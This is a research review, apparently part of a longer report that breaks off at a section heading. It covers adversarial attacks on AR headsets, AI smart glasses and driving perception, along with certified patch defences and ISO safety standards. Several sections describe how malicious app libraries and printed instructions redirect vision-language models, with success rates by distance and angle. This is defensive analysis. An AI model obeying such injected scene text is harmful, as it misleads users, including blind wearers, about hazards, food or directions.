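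Wang, Yao and colleagues tested their four Vision Pro attacks on 26 people, using cloned objects, false objects, disguises and altered product details. The attacks changed behaviour in 85% to 100% of cases, and the most successful attacks were also the hardest to detect. Nobody suspected an attacker. 88% of participants walked around obstacles that they knew were not real, but a detour takes little effort, so this does not mean that people would obey a virtual instruction to do something dangerous. The result was similar in a virtual reality test reported in IoT World Today's *Researchers Discover Vulnerability in Virtual Reality Systems*, where only 37% of users noticed a glitch when the attack began and only one person suspected malice.

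These findings conflict with VIM-Sense's standard prompt, which says that users are not easily fooled. When Xiu and Gorlatova changed the prompt to say that users are easily fooled, the system caught 13 more attacks, but false alarms rose from 24 to 125, more than half of the harmless content.

### Limiting what apps may draw

A platform could instead refuse to show certain overlays. *Security and Privacy Approaches in Mixed Reality* (2018) describes Arya, a prototype that sits between apps and the display and enforces rules about what they may draw. One rule makes an app's content transparent, or removes it, if it covers a person or a road sign. The platform can apply this rule without a long analysis of what the content means, but it still has to recognise the person or sign. A patch that hides a sign from the platform's object detector would also remove the sign's protection. Arya's developers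 tested the prototype in simulated scenes.

The main drawback of a rule about position is that it would also restrict apps that cover things for good reason. A translation app, for example, replaces the words on a sign, which has the same format as an attack in Xiu and Gorlatova's taxonomy. The rule cannot distinguish a correct translation from a false one. The platform could require the app to show its translation beside the sign, which would take up more of the view but leave the original readable.

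Another option is to keep all overlays partly transparent. This would prevent an app from hiding a hazard completely, but it would make games and furniture previews less convincing. It would do little against false signals, since 15 of the 21 participants in Cheng and colleagues' study clicked on a box they could see through.

Labels showing where content comes from would interfere less with app design. Cheng and colleagues propose trusted indicators of the source, and Wang, Yao and colleagues also want platforms to track the source. If the operating system drew an outline that no app could remove, users could immediately spot a cloned object or a false digit. But outlines would clutter the view if all legitimate virtual content had them too. A label would also not always change what people did, since most people walked around obstacles they knew were virtual.

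Platforms can also withhold camera images from apps, which makes precise changes to unfamiliar signs much harder. But translation and object-labelling apps would then stop working, and independent detectors might too. According to *Vision Language Model-Based Solution for Obstruction Attack in AR* (2025), limited access to the Quest 3's camera forced the Duke group to recover the raw view from a video stream of the display for its first headset version of ViDDAR. A platform that restricts camera access would probably have to run the detector itself.

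The easiest measure for honest apps is a button or gesture that turns off every overlay and shows the unaltered scene, which Cheng and colleagues also recommend. Users don't have to suspect an attack to use it, because they have just as much reason to do so if they think the headset has a glitch. It doesn't protect against an altered exit number that looks normal.

For covered hazards and darkened views, limits on overlays would probably protect users better than detection, because a platform can apply them before the user takes a step. Altered meanings are harder to prevent, because unless the platform bans overlays on text, it has to judge whether the new words are true, which is the slow part of VIM-Sense. The platform could hold back any overlay that touches a sign until the check is finished, but then an accurate translation would appear seven seconds late, after a cyclist had passed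 the sign.

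## AI glasses that describe a scene wrongly

An overlay that covers a sign deceives the user directly. An attacker can instead deceive the recognition system in AI glasses that answer questions about a scene, and the user may trust the answer. Blind wearers often cannot check it by looking, as sighted wearers usually can. Meta promotes its glasses to blind people for reading text aloud. Lindblom (2026), in *Partnership gifts Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to blind veterans in Detroit*, reports that two organisations gave 20 pairs to veterans with vision loss that September.

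### From a question to a spoken answer

Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Evil Vizier*, reviewed more than 95 papers on headsets and glasses that use language models, then attacked four such systems. A question typically passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Where an outsider can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The microphone records the user, and software converts the speech to text | Malicious code in the app can detect the question or add to the text |
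| Image | The camera captures the scene | Stickers, signs and screens in view; virtual text that an app draws over the image |
| Remote model | A server receives the text and image, and a model writes a reply | Only through the text and image, unless the attacker can break into the server |
| Answer | The device reads the reply aloud or displays it as a label | Malicious code in the app can play another answer over it |

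Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI* describes a similar process for a phone app that blind people use. The user takes a photograph, Be My Eyes sends it to OpenAI for analysis, and the phone reads out the reply. A user who doubts the reply can call a sighted volunteer.

The assistants in AI glasses often answer from a single photograph, so an attack has to work only once, whereas a car's software can compare dozens of frames before it brakes.

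### Four attacks on four devices

Only the attack on the Ray-Ban glasses worked just by changing the surroundings. The other three needed a malicious software library, ready-made code that a developer adds to an app for a useful function without knowing what else it does.

| Device and model | What the attacker controlled | What the user saw or heard | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses, Llama | A sticker on food packaging or a message on a screen | False nutritional information, or an advert instead of a description | Poor food choices, confusion |
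| Meta Quest 3, GPT-4o | A library in the app | A false answer over the real one, such as the wrong direction to a door | Walking the wrong way |
| Android device with Google's XR-Objects, Gemini 2.0 Flash | A library in the app | Labels with a false price, calorie count or allergy information | A bad purchase or an allergic reaction |
| Microsoft HoloLens 2 with LLMR, GPT models | A library in the app | The wrong virtual object, or an invisible one that blocked the controls | Loss of control over the app, leaked location data |

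Zhang and colleagues also tested undisguised hazards on the Ray-Ban glasses. The assistant explained how to wash a pile of dishes without mentioning the phone among them. It also gave a heating time for a bowl in a microwave without pointing out that the bowl held only a metal spoon. These are ordinary mistakes, but an attacker could arrange such scenes. GPT-4o on the Quest 3 also missed the phone but warned about the metal in the microwave.

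The library on the Quest 3 could not block the user's question, but it could detect when the user asked one. It then sent the model its own question so that the false answer played over the real one. When the researchers tried to make the model suggest a dangerous movement, the model refused, and the user heard only the refusal. A library that can play sound in an app might not need the model, since it could play a recording instead. The weakness is therefore partly in how much access apps give to libraries.

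XR-Objects labels objects without the user asking a question. It sends the model a screenshot that includes virtual content, so the library drew faint text over the view for the model to read. The user could easily miss this text but saw the resulting false label.

LLMR writes code for virtual objects that the user requests, rather than describing scenes. The library added its own instructions to the request, so a user who asked for a sphere could get a cube, lose other objects in the scene or unknowingly run code that logged their location.

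The researchers tested one defence, and only against the LLMR attack. They asked GPT-5 to inspect 14 malicious instructions and the code that each produced. It flagged four instructions and four pieces of code, which together exposed six of the 14 attacks. The researchers did not report how often it would flag harmless code.

Zhang and colleagues give examples showing that each attack is possible, but they did not report success rates or test the attacks on users.

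### Printed instructions and ten older models

An attacker who changes only the surroundings does not need to put code in anyone's app. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, measured how often printed instructions redirect general-purpose models. In CHAI, Burbano and colleagues used a similar attack against driving models, but Ling's attacker does not know the user's question and cannot test messages on the target system. Software generates about 100 candidate messages, and the attacker keeps the one that a separate model reads most accurately in simulated scenes.

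The ten targets were three versions of GPT-4, three of Gemini 1, two of Claude 3.5 and two of Llama 3.2. The models answered questions, planned tasks and made navigation decisions in a simulated city and simulated building interiors. The attack's highest success rate was 98%, reached against several models. Its average across all models, tasks and simulators was about 80%, with 77% for questions, 78% for planning and 83% for navigation. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 28%.

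These rates may be too high, because any reply containing the attacker's chosen word counted as a successful attack. A reply that quoted the notice to warn the user would have counted as a success. If the word was "stop", a sensible navigation reply might also have contained it by chance.

For the physical tests, Ling and colleagues used a small ground vehicle with a camera, not glasses. Six of the models gave it navigation commands. The headline success rates were 80% to 98%, but they depended heavily on the position of the notice:

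| Condition | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m away | 93% | 81–99% |
| 2 m away | 90% | 67–98% |
| 3 m away | 77% | 50–89% |
| 4 m away | 60% | 36–71% |
| 5 m away | 23% | 5–36% |
| Viewed straight on | 92% | 67–99% |
| Viewed from 45° | 71% | 53–82% |
| Viewed from 60° | 15% | 3–31% |
| Daylight | 91% | 61–100% |
| Night | 86% | 55–97% |

The attack mostly failed at 60 degrees, although the paper calls it highly robust to changes in viewpoint. Distance is probably a bigger obstacle with glasses than with a vehicle. A vehicle driving towards a notice eventually gets close enough to read it, whereas a person who asks one question from 5 metres away gets an answer based on that view. Larger lettering would work from further away, but other people would notice it more easily. Writing the message in Chinese, French or Spanish cut the average success rate from 94% to between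 43% and 52%.

### Photographs taken through glasses

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in conditions closer to real use. They placed printed messages in indoor scenes, took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses, and gave the photographs to 12 models. Across six tasks, the attacks succeeded 27% of the time on average at 1 metre and 13% at 2.5 metres.

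These rates are much lower than Ling's. Newer models cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-4o. At 1 metre, the attack worked on that model 93% of the time in Ling's test and 26% in Li's. The tasks differed, and Li and colleagues defined success more strictly. In their test of directions to an exit, for example, an attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the notice.

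One of their tasks is especially relevant to blind users. The user asks whether the way ahead is safe, and a notice near some stairs contains a false assurance. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for half of the models, with the average for all 12:

| Model | False answer about safety | Same, with text filter | False direction to exit, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 100% | 15% | 100% |
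| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 8% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Average of all 12 | 49% | 8% | 37% |

The scores mostly differ by multiples of about four percentage points, which suggests that each model gave only about 26 answers per task. Even so, the differences between models are too large to be due to chance alone. A model that resists one kind of false message may accept another, as Gemini 3 Flash did.

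Li and colleagues found that larger models were generally easier to attack, while Zhang and colleagues advise developers to use the most powerful models available. Both could be right. Stronger models may be better at spotting hazards, but Burbano and colleagues suggested that they are also easier to redirect because they are better at reading text.

The text filter finds writing in the photograph, uses a language model to judge whether each piece looks like a malicious instruction, and blurs those that do. The researchers did not measure how often it blurred harmless signs. Ling and colleagues found that masking all text gave the strongest protection, but a blind user could then not have a sign or medicine label read out. Selective masking preserved more useful text but stopped fewer attacks.

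Neither study tested the assistant built into the glasses, which may have its own protections. The Ray-Ban examples in *Evil Vizier* did test it, but they date from 2025. *Reading Between the Pixels* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which complied with 22% of harmful requests written inside images, compared with 8% for GPT-4o. The test was digital and measured whether models refuse harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about false scene descriptions. No published test of printed instructions appears to combine the latest models with glasses now on sale.

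### A question at the kerb

Suppose a blind person at the kerb asks their glasses whether it is safe to cross. Someone has attached a notice to the pole beside them, falsely stating that the road is clear. The notice is 1 or 2 metres away, within the range where printed instructions worked best. If it were on the far side of a road 7 metres wide, it would be farther away than any distance tested in the two studies.

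The attack can cause an injury only if the photograph includes the notice, the model's description follows the notice despite any traffic in the picture, and the user then steps out in front of a vehicle that cannot stop in time. Nobody has tested this whole sequence, and the safety task in *Devil in the Lens* involved stairs instead of traffic.

Crossing a road based on one photograph would be dangerous even without an attacker. GPT-4o took about 6 seconds to answer in Xiu and colleagues' tests. If the person then needs 5 seconds to cross, a car at 50 km/h travels about 150 metres between the taking of the photograph and the end of the crossing, so the photograph would have to show at least that much clear road in each direction.

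Models also miss things that are in the picture. In *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026), Qwen-VL failed to report vehicles in 16% of the street images that contained them. Gemma-4 missed only 6% of vehicles but 46% of crossings.

Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026) tell users not to cross the street with help from its volunteers or AI. Meta's *How to use detailed responses on AI glasses* warns that answers may be inaccurate and that the feature is not a mobility aid. Even the human mobility specialists at Guide Dogs NSW, who assist people remotely, do not talk to a person who is crossing a road.

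Many blind pedestrians would also have reason to doubt the answer, so an attack at the kerb could deceive the model without deceiving them. They can listen for traffic, and a guide dog may refuse to step out. In *Sighted by Default* (2025), 14 of 15 participants wanted audio that leaves their ears free for this kind of listening. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) were cautious about relying on AI for navigation, especially under time pressure.

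Wrong descriptions of food and medicine may be more likely to cause harm, because hearing, a cane or a guide dog cannot reveal a hidden allergen. Be My Eyes forbids using its AI to check for allergens or read dosages, but people use such tools for both. An adversarial sticker on a packet would also be close to the camera and directly in view.

### Noticing the mistake

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an app on GPT-4o, which 20 blind or low-vision people used in everyday life for two weeks. The participants asked 626 follow-up questions about their photographs. The app answered 22.2% of them incorrectly and declined to answer 10.8%, yet users rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. When the questions concerned text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained an error. Some errors were hard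 to notice, such as a dose given as 200 mg instead of 100 mg. These were ordinary mistakes, made without any attack on the app, and users already had trouble recognising them.

Users trust some answers more than others. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) would double-check anything about medicine, but for less important questions, participants often blamed errors on their own photography. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites earlier research in which blind users who accepted an answer were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. People with some sight can check the display against what they see. Every participant in *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a study of an AR navigation app for people with low vision, noticed recognition errors this way.

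A sighted passenger in a driverless car can look at the road and feel the car brake for no reason, but may have no time to prevent a collision. A blind person with AI glasses still decides whether to move and can wait or ask someone else, but a false answer may sound exactly like a true one. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) recommends that assistants tell users when an image is unclear and hand difficult tasks over to a person. This would help with a blurred photograph, but perhaps not with a clear photograph of a false notice, because the model might not flag it as uncertain.

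None of the attack studies reports an injury, or even a person acting on a false description. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, argues that safety claims need evidence from real routes, including how users respond and how often they narrowly avoid an accident. The same evidence would show whether these attacks are dangerous in practice.

An injury might also be hard to trace to an attack. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which about 40% of legally blind people had an accident or fall at least once a month, so one more fall might not seem unusual. The Tempe investigators had detailed logs from the car, but Be My Eyes deletes its AI descriptions after 30 days unless the user saves them.

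## A defence against patches that comes with a proof

*IPG* (2025) sorts defences against adversarial patches into three groups: those that train the model to resist patches, those that find and remove patches, and certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof. Only a certified defence can rule out attacks that nobody has tried yet, and its proof holds only under stated conditions, such as a limit on patch size.

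### Why common defences disappoint

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while training it and teach it the correct answers for the attacked images:

minimise over the model's weights, maximise over the attack d: average of L(x + d, y)

The model learns to resist the kinds of attack this search finds. A real attacker may choose a pattern, size or position the search never tried, and *IPG* notes that patches are particularly difficult because their position varies. *PBCAT* (2025) applies the method to object detectors. Retraining also helped the multi-camera models that a camouflaged vehicle had fooled, but the researchers used the same camouflage to retrain and test them.

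Input cleaning tries to remove the attack before the model processes the image. One early method borrowed from watermark removal and filled in suspicious areas, and another smoothed them. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, report that both failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Such an adaptive attacker includes the cleaning step in the optimisation and searches for a patch that still works afterwards. If the defence raises an alarm instead, the attacker adds a penalty for triggering it:

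maximise L(x + d, y) − λ × alarm score of x + d

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) describe a recent alarm of this kind for driving models. They simulated three attacks on two models' cameras: blur like that from sound waves disturbing an image stabiliser, coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference, and small digital changes that create ghost objects. On a 1.1 km route in CARLA, continuous blur cut one model's driving score from 100 to 0.13.

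Their detector compares the views of three cameras across two successive frames and labels the scene as normal or as one of the three attacks. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each, but it had trained on the same three attacks. When the researchers looked only for images that differed from normal ones, they could partly separate the blurred images but not the other two kinds, so a subtle new attack might go unnoticed.

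Sahu and colleagues assume attackers do not know about the detector. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which is plausible for two of the attacks. The argument does not apply to the ghost objects, because the attacker who creates them already computes the pixel changes.

### Covering every place a patch could be

PatchCleanser protects image classifiers, not object detectors. A patch has no effect on the classifier if a mask hides the patch. The defender does not know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser tries masks all over the image.

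The masks have to be larger than the patch, or it would take thousands of them to cover every position. If the mask moves in steps of s pixels, it needs this width:

mask width = patch width + s − 1

Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide and the patch is at most 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image's area. With steps of 33 pixels, the mask is 64 pixels wide, and six positions across and six down are enough. Wherever the patch is, at least one of these 36 masks hides all of it. The software then works as follows:

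1. It covers the image with each mask in turn and classifies every version. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it checks each label that differs from the majority. It keeps the mask that produced the label in place and adds each of the 36 masks as a second one. If the label never changes, the software returns it.
3. If no minority label passes this check, it returns the majority label.

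For example, a patch might make a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit". Most masks miss the patch, so most of the labels are wrong. With the mask that hides the patch, the classifier labels the sign "stop". That label stays the same whatever a second mask covers, so the software returns "stop".

### Why the label cannot change

The guarantee applies to an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself.

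Suppose a picture of a stop sign passes this test, and an attacker then adds a patch within the size limit. Call the mask that hides the patch A. With A in place, the attacked picture is identical to the clean picture with A in place. The classifier therefore labels it "stop", and no second mask changes that. A wrong label would have to get through one of the three steps:

- Step 1 returns a label only if all the masks agree. Mask A gives "stop", so they can agree only on "stop".
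- Step 2 returns a minority label only if it survives every second mask. One of those is A, which hides the patch and gives "stop", so a wrong label fails.
- Step 3 returns the majority label only if every minority label has failed. If the majority were wrong, the "stop" from mask A would be a minority label. It would have passed step 2, and the software would never have reached step 3.

The proof holds whatever the patch looks like and even if the attacker knows the classifier, the masks and the procedure, so adapting the attack to the defence does not help. An image that fails the test has no guarantee, though it may still be robust.

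### What the guarantee costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass the two-mask test. On ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, an undefended model labelled 84.8% of clean images correctly. With PatchCleanser set for a patch covering 2% of the image, the same type of model labelled 83.9% correctly, and its certified accuracy was 62.1%. On an easier dataset with ten classes, the defended model labelled 99.6% of clean images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 96.4%.

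Certified accuracy on ImageNet falls as the assumed attacker gets stronger:

| Assumed attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square patch, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square patch, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square patch, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square patch, 8% | 46.1% |
| One square patch, 25% | 20.5% |
| One rectangle of any shape, up to 1% (500 images) | 49.8% |
| Two square patches, 1% each (500 images) | 45.8% |

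PatchCleanser is also slow. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds per image on one older graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 9 metres in that time. A version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%. Several cards could share the work, because the software can classify the masked images at the same time.

### Certified classifiers since then

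Later research has tried to make this defence faster. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masking, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of the square of that number. *PatchCURE* (2023) can mask the features inside a network instead of the image.

Newer methods have not clearly improved on PatchCleanser's accuracy. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the guarantee to images with several labels, still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for single labels. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared newer methods on ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCURE had a clean accuracy of 81.4% and a certified accuracy of 53.4%, while MRCert itself had 81.3% and 39.5%. These certified accuracies are only roughly comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, because the underlying models differ.

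MRCert's figure is lower, but it can issue a certificate for the image a car actually receives, using up to four masks at once. PatchCleanser can return the right label for an attacked sign, but it can't show that its guarantee applies, because the two-mask test needs a clean image and its correct label, and a car has neither. In a test with real patches covering 0.5% of the image, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% of the images that had fooled the undefended model, while PatchCURE certified none. The certificate rules out a change of label by a patch of the assumed size, but the model could still have mislabelled the clean image. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

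Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that is easier to give, since it ensures only that an attack will raise an alarm. An earlier masking method could guarantee this for up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to some images that the model misclassifies. But with certified detection, an attacker can set off the alarm at will, and a driverless car may have to stop each time.

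The masks themselves can hide a digit on a traffic sign. If a sign 75 cm wide fills the image, the 64-pixel mask covers a square 21 cm across. With the "3" hidden, a 35 mph sign could equally be a 45 mph sign.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) masks every training image, which should teach the classifier to recognise signs from the parts left visible. PatchCleanser's procedure stays the same, so the proof still holds. However, no training can recover a digit that the mask completely hides. If two signs differ only under the mask, the classifier has to give both the same label, so at most one of them can be certified.

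### From labels to boxes

A car's software also has to find the sign or pedestrian in a much larger scene. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extends masking to object detectors. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector on each side of every line, which makes 120 partial images. Some of these do not contain the patch, and the defender does not need to know its size or shape.

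The detector also runs on the whole image. If more than 60% of a box from a partial image lies inside a box of the same class from the whole image, the software discards it as a duplicate. It merges similar boxes among those that remain and adds the results to the output. An attacker who erases a pedestrian from the whole image cannot erase the pedestrian's box from a partial image that excludes the patch. Adding a false box to the whole image also fails to hide the pedestrian if the partial-image box fits closely enough, because the false box must cover part of the pedestrian to get the partial-image box discarded.

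The guarantee is that the output contains a box of the right class for which:

area of the object inside the box ÷ area of the object > T

In the main tests T is zero, so any overlap counts. The guarantee covers only hiding attacks. The method adds boxes but never removes any that the ordinary detector found, so it cannot stop an appearing attack. The partial images may give an attacker more chances to create a false object, although boxes found in those images need a higher confidence score.

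No certified detector from 2025 or 2026 appears to have better published figures for driving images than ObjectSeeker. On KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car, ObjectSeeker had an average precision of 92.9% with the YOLOR detector, compared with 93.2% for YOLOR alone, which has no guarantee. The table shows the share of objects with a guarantee against one patch covering 1% of the image. DetectorGuard is an earlier certified defence that only raises an alarm.

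| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 24.2% | 82.3% |
| Close to the object | 8.3% | 48.9% |
| Overlapping the object | 0.7% | 10.3% |

The 82.3% is less impressive than it looks because even a box that touches just a corner of the object counts. Xiang and colleagues set the detector to find 80% of the objects by the usual standard, which requires a close fit, so the guarantee could not cover 82.3% of them by that standard. On a general dataset, averaging over stricter values of T lowered the share of objects with a guarantee from 58.9% to 34.5% for far patches and from 18.0% to 4.4% for overlapping patches.

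The 10.3% figure matters most for road signs, because most attackers put their stickers on the sign itself, but it may be too pessimistic. In a 1,920 by 1,080 image from a camera with a 90-degree view, a stop sign 75 cm wide is about 48 pixels across at 15 metres, while a square patch covering 1% of the image is 144 pixels across. Such a patch can hide the entire sign, in which case no defence could find it. A test with patches sized in proportion to the object would better measure the threat from stickers.

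ObjectSeeker can process 25 images a second, but only with ten lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics cards. Most automated cars have several cameras, which increases the number of images to process.

### The attacker in the proof and attackers on the road

The proofs assume one patch on a camera image, and PatchCleanser's also assumes a limit on its size. Few of the attacks that researchers have tried on real cars or outdoors fit that description:

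| Attack | How it compares with the assumed attacker |
|---|---|
| Tape on a 35 mph sign | One small patch, but the sign may be unreadable with two masks on it |
| Stickers on a stop sign (RP2) | Several patches spread over the sign |
| Full-size printed signs | The attacker can alter the whole sign |
| Sign-like artwork, projected pedestrians | The attacker adds a false object |
| Pulsed light, heat lamps | The attack can change most of the image |
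| Lasers and mirrors | The attack targets LiDAR, not the camera |
| Written commands | One patch may hold the text, but the driving model outputs an action or a path, not one label for the image |

Masking can deal with several patches, but it takes more masks. PatchCleanser needs every pair of masks to hide two patches, and combinations of four to certify the result. In the *MRCert* comparison, neither PatchCURE nor the smoothing method that Zhou and colleagues tested could certify a single image against two patches of about 5% each. No masking method can defend against a pattern across the whole sign, because hiding the pattern also hides the sign. A map or another sensor would have to supply the missing information.

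A guarantee against written commands would require the model to give the same answer with and without the text, but the answer should change if the text is a genuine "Road Closed" sign.

In other respects the assumed attacker is stronger than a real one. The proofs hold even if the attacker knows the model fully and can give the patch any pixel values, without printing errors or changes in light. Attackers without full knowledge of the model failed in 28 of the 30 combinations in the four-car test. Certified accuracy is therefore a minimum for the attacks it covers, which makes it useful as safety evidence.

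A guarantee could protect a car better than the single-image figures imply if the car keeps detected signs in memory, as three of the four production cars did. Such a car would need only one guaranteed detection, early enough in its approach, to defeat a hiding attack. Xiang and colleagues suggest running ObjectSeeker on only some frames to save time, which would suit this use of memory. Neither they nor the researchers who tested the four cars tried combining ObjectSeeker with sign memory.

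## Arguing that an object detector is safe under ISO/PAS 8800

A guarantee for a single camera image does not show that a whole car is safe. To argue that the car is safe, carmakers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several industry standards describe how to build one for a car that relies on machine learning, but they were not written mainly to address attacks.

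### Which standard covers a sticker

Four documents cover most of what the safety argument has to address. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes all four, one of them jointly with the engineering body SAE International. The oldest, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards caused by systems that have no fault. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components.

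| Document | Hazards it covers | Official wording on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hardware failures and design faults, such as a dead camera or a software bug | ISO's overview of the standards does not list attacks under it |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Inadequate specification or performance, such as a detector that misses signs in fog | The scope excludes "cybersecurity threats" |
| ISO/SAE 21434:2021 | Cybersecurity risks to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Attacks are its subject, but it "does not prescribe specific technology or solutions" |
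| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Inadequate outputs, design errors and hardware errors in AI components | The scope and introduction do not mention attacks |

Uber's system in the Tempe crash had no goal for pedestrians who cross mid-block. ISO 21448 covers this kind of gap in the specification.

A sticker on a stop sign is harder to classify, because nothing in the car is broken and nobody has broken into a computer. The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 seem broad enough to include it. The standard defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions, and a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". A detector that misses a stickered sign has such a characteristic. However, an attack must also threaten a property such as the integrity of something valuable, and a sticker doesn't alter any file or message in the car. To count the sticker as an attack, a carmaker would have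 to treat the car's list of detected objects as the valuable thing, and a sign missing from that list as a loss of integrity.

ISO 21448 could also apply. Its introduction says that it covers the weaknesses of AI algorithms and the effects of roadside infrastructure, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on security vulnerabilities (ISO, 2022). The same weakness in a detector could therefore fall under either standard, depending on intent. When a sticker makes a car miss a stop sign, the cause is an ordinary performance problem if a teenager put it there for fun, but an attack if someone put it there to cause a crash.

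Researchers have also treated such attacks as both a cybersecurity problem and an ISO 21448 problem. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that they are usually classed as cybersecurity problems, but connects them to open problems under ISO 21448, such as rare scenarios and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) uses the ISO 21448 process to work out which parts of a system fail when an attacker compromises a sensor.

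A carmaker probably needs both the security and the safety approach. Security engineers can describe what an attacker can do, and safety engineers know how the car behaves when a sign is missing. But each team may assume the other is dealing with adversarial stickers. ISO's table of publications related to ISO/PAS 8800 does not include the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so a team that followed only the cross-references in that table would not find it.

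### From a missed sign to a requirement

Hawkins (2025) worked through an example for the British Standards Institution in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The example is a detector that finds traffic signs in camera images and passes its detections to an automated car's tracking and decision software.

The argument starts with the vehicle as a whole. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then use the number of signs the car will meet to calculate the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but suppose the limit is one missed sign per million miles and the car meets 100 stop signs every 1,000 miles. It can then miss no more than one sign in 100,000.

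The engineers next consider the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the decision stage needs, and the car's speed and worst-case braking. From these, Hawkins derives three safety requirements:

- The detector must find stop signs on the car's path, in the right place, in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- It must not report stop signs that do not exist.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

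At 30 mph and 30 frames a second, a camera records about 180 frames over 80 metres. If the detector misses the sign in a random 5% of frames, it misses it in about nine and still finds it in good time. But if the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector could also meet the requirement by finding 95% of signs in every frame and never finding the other 5%. A car with that detector would miss one stop sign in 20, far more than one in 100,000. Applying the requirement to each approach to a sign would rule this out.

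The requirement on false signs is also unclear. The detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists. If this means that false signs may appear in up to 1% of frames, the detector could produce one about every three seconds, and the tracker would have to filter them out.

Hawkins then merges the three requirements into one that developers can test directly, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes, so a good result on one can offset a poor result on another. Hawkins therefore asks developers to justify 0.90 as high enough to satisfy all three safety requirements, but does not work through the justification.

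### Data, design and verification

The detector has to reach 0.90 in a range of conditions. Hawkins lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare and three of ambient light. A sign can also be up to 50% obscured, and it can be undamaged, slightly damaged or severely damaged. Together these make 1,728 combinations, and the training data must represent every one that can occur.

The car in the example will drive in Britain, but the data are about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign taken in Germany. The developers remove the signs that Britain does not use and check that the car's camera performs similarly to the one that took the images. If the original images were spread evenly, there would be about 30 for each combination of conditions, which is less than one for each kind of sign. Some combinations are impossible, but real photographs would still leave many gaps. Hawkins fills some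 of these gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. People check samples of the AI-generated images.

The developers start from a detector built for an autonomous truck because adapting an existing model takes fewer resources than training a new one. They train many candidates, keep those that meet the requirements, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. They record the reasons for each choice in a development log.

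People who did not develop the model then assemble the verification images. They add extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The DeepCert method measures how much haze the detector can tolerate. The chosen model scores at least 0.90 at haze levels up to 0.5. Hawkins wants the detector to find stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the example includes no human result for comparison.

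The assurance argument has five parts, one added at each stage. They cover the safety requirements, the machine-learning requirements, the data, model development, and verification. The documents produced during these stages serve as evidence. If the detector fails in thick fog, the developers can collect more data, change the design, or ask the vehicle's engineers to restrict when the car may drive itself.

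### Where an attacker could enter the argument

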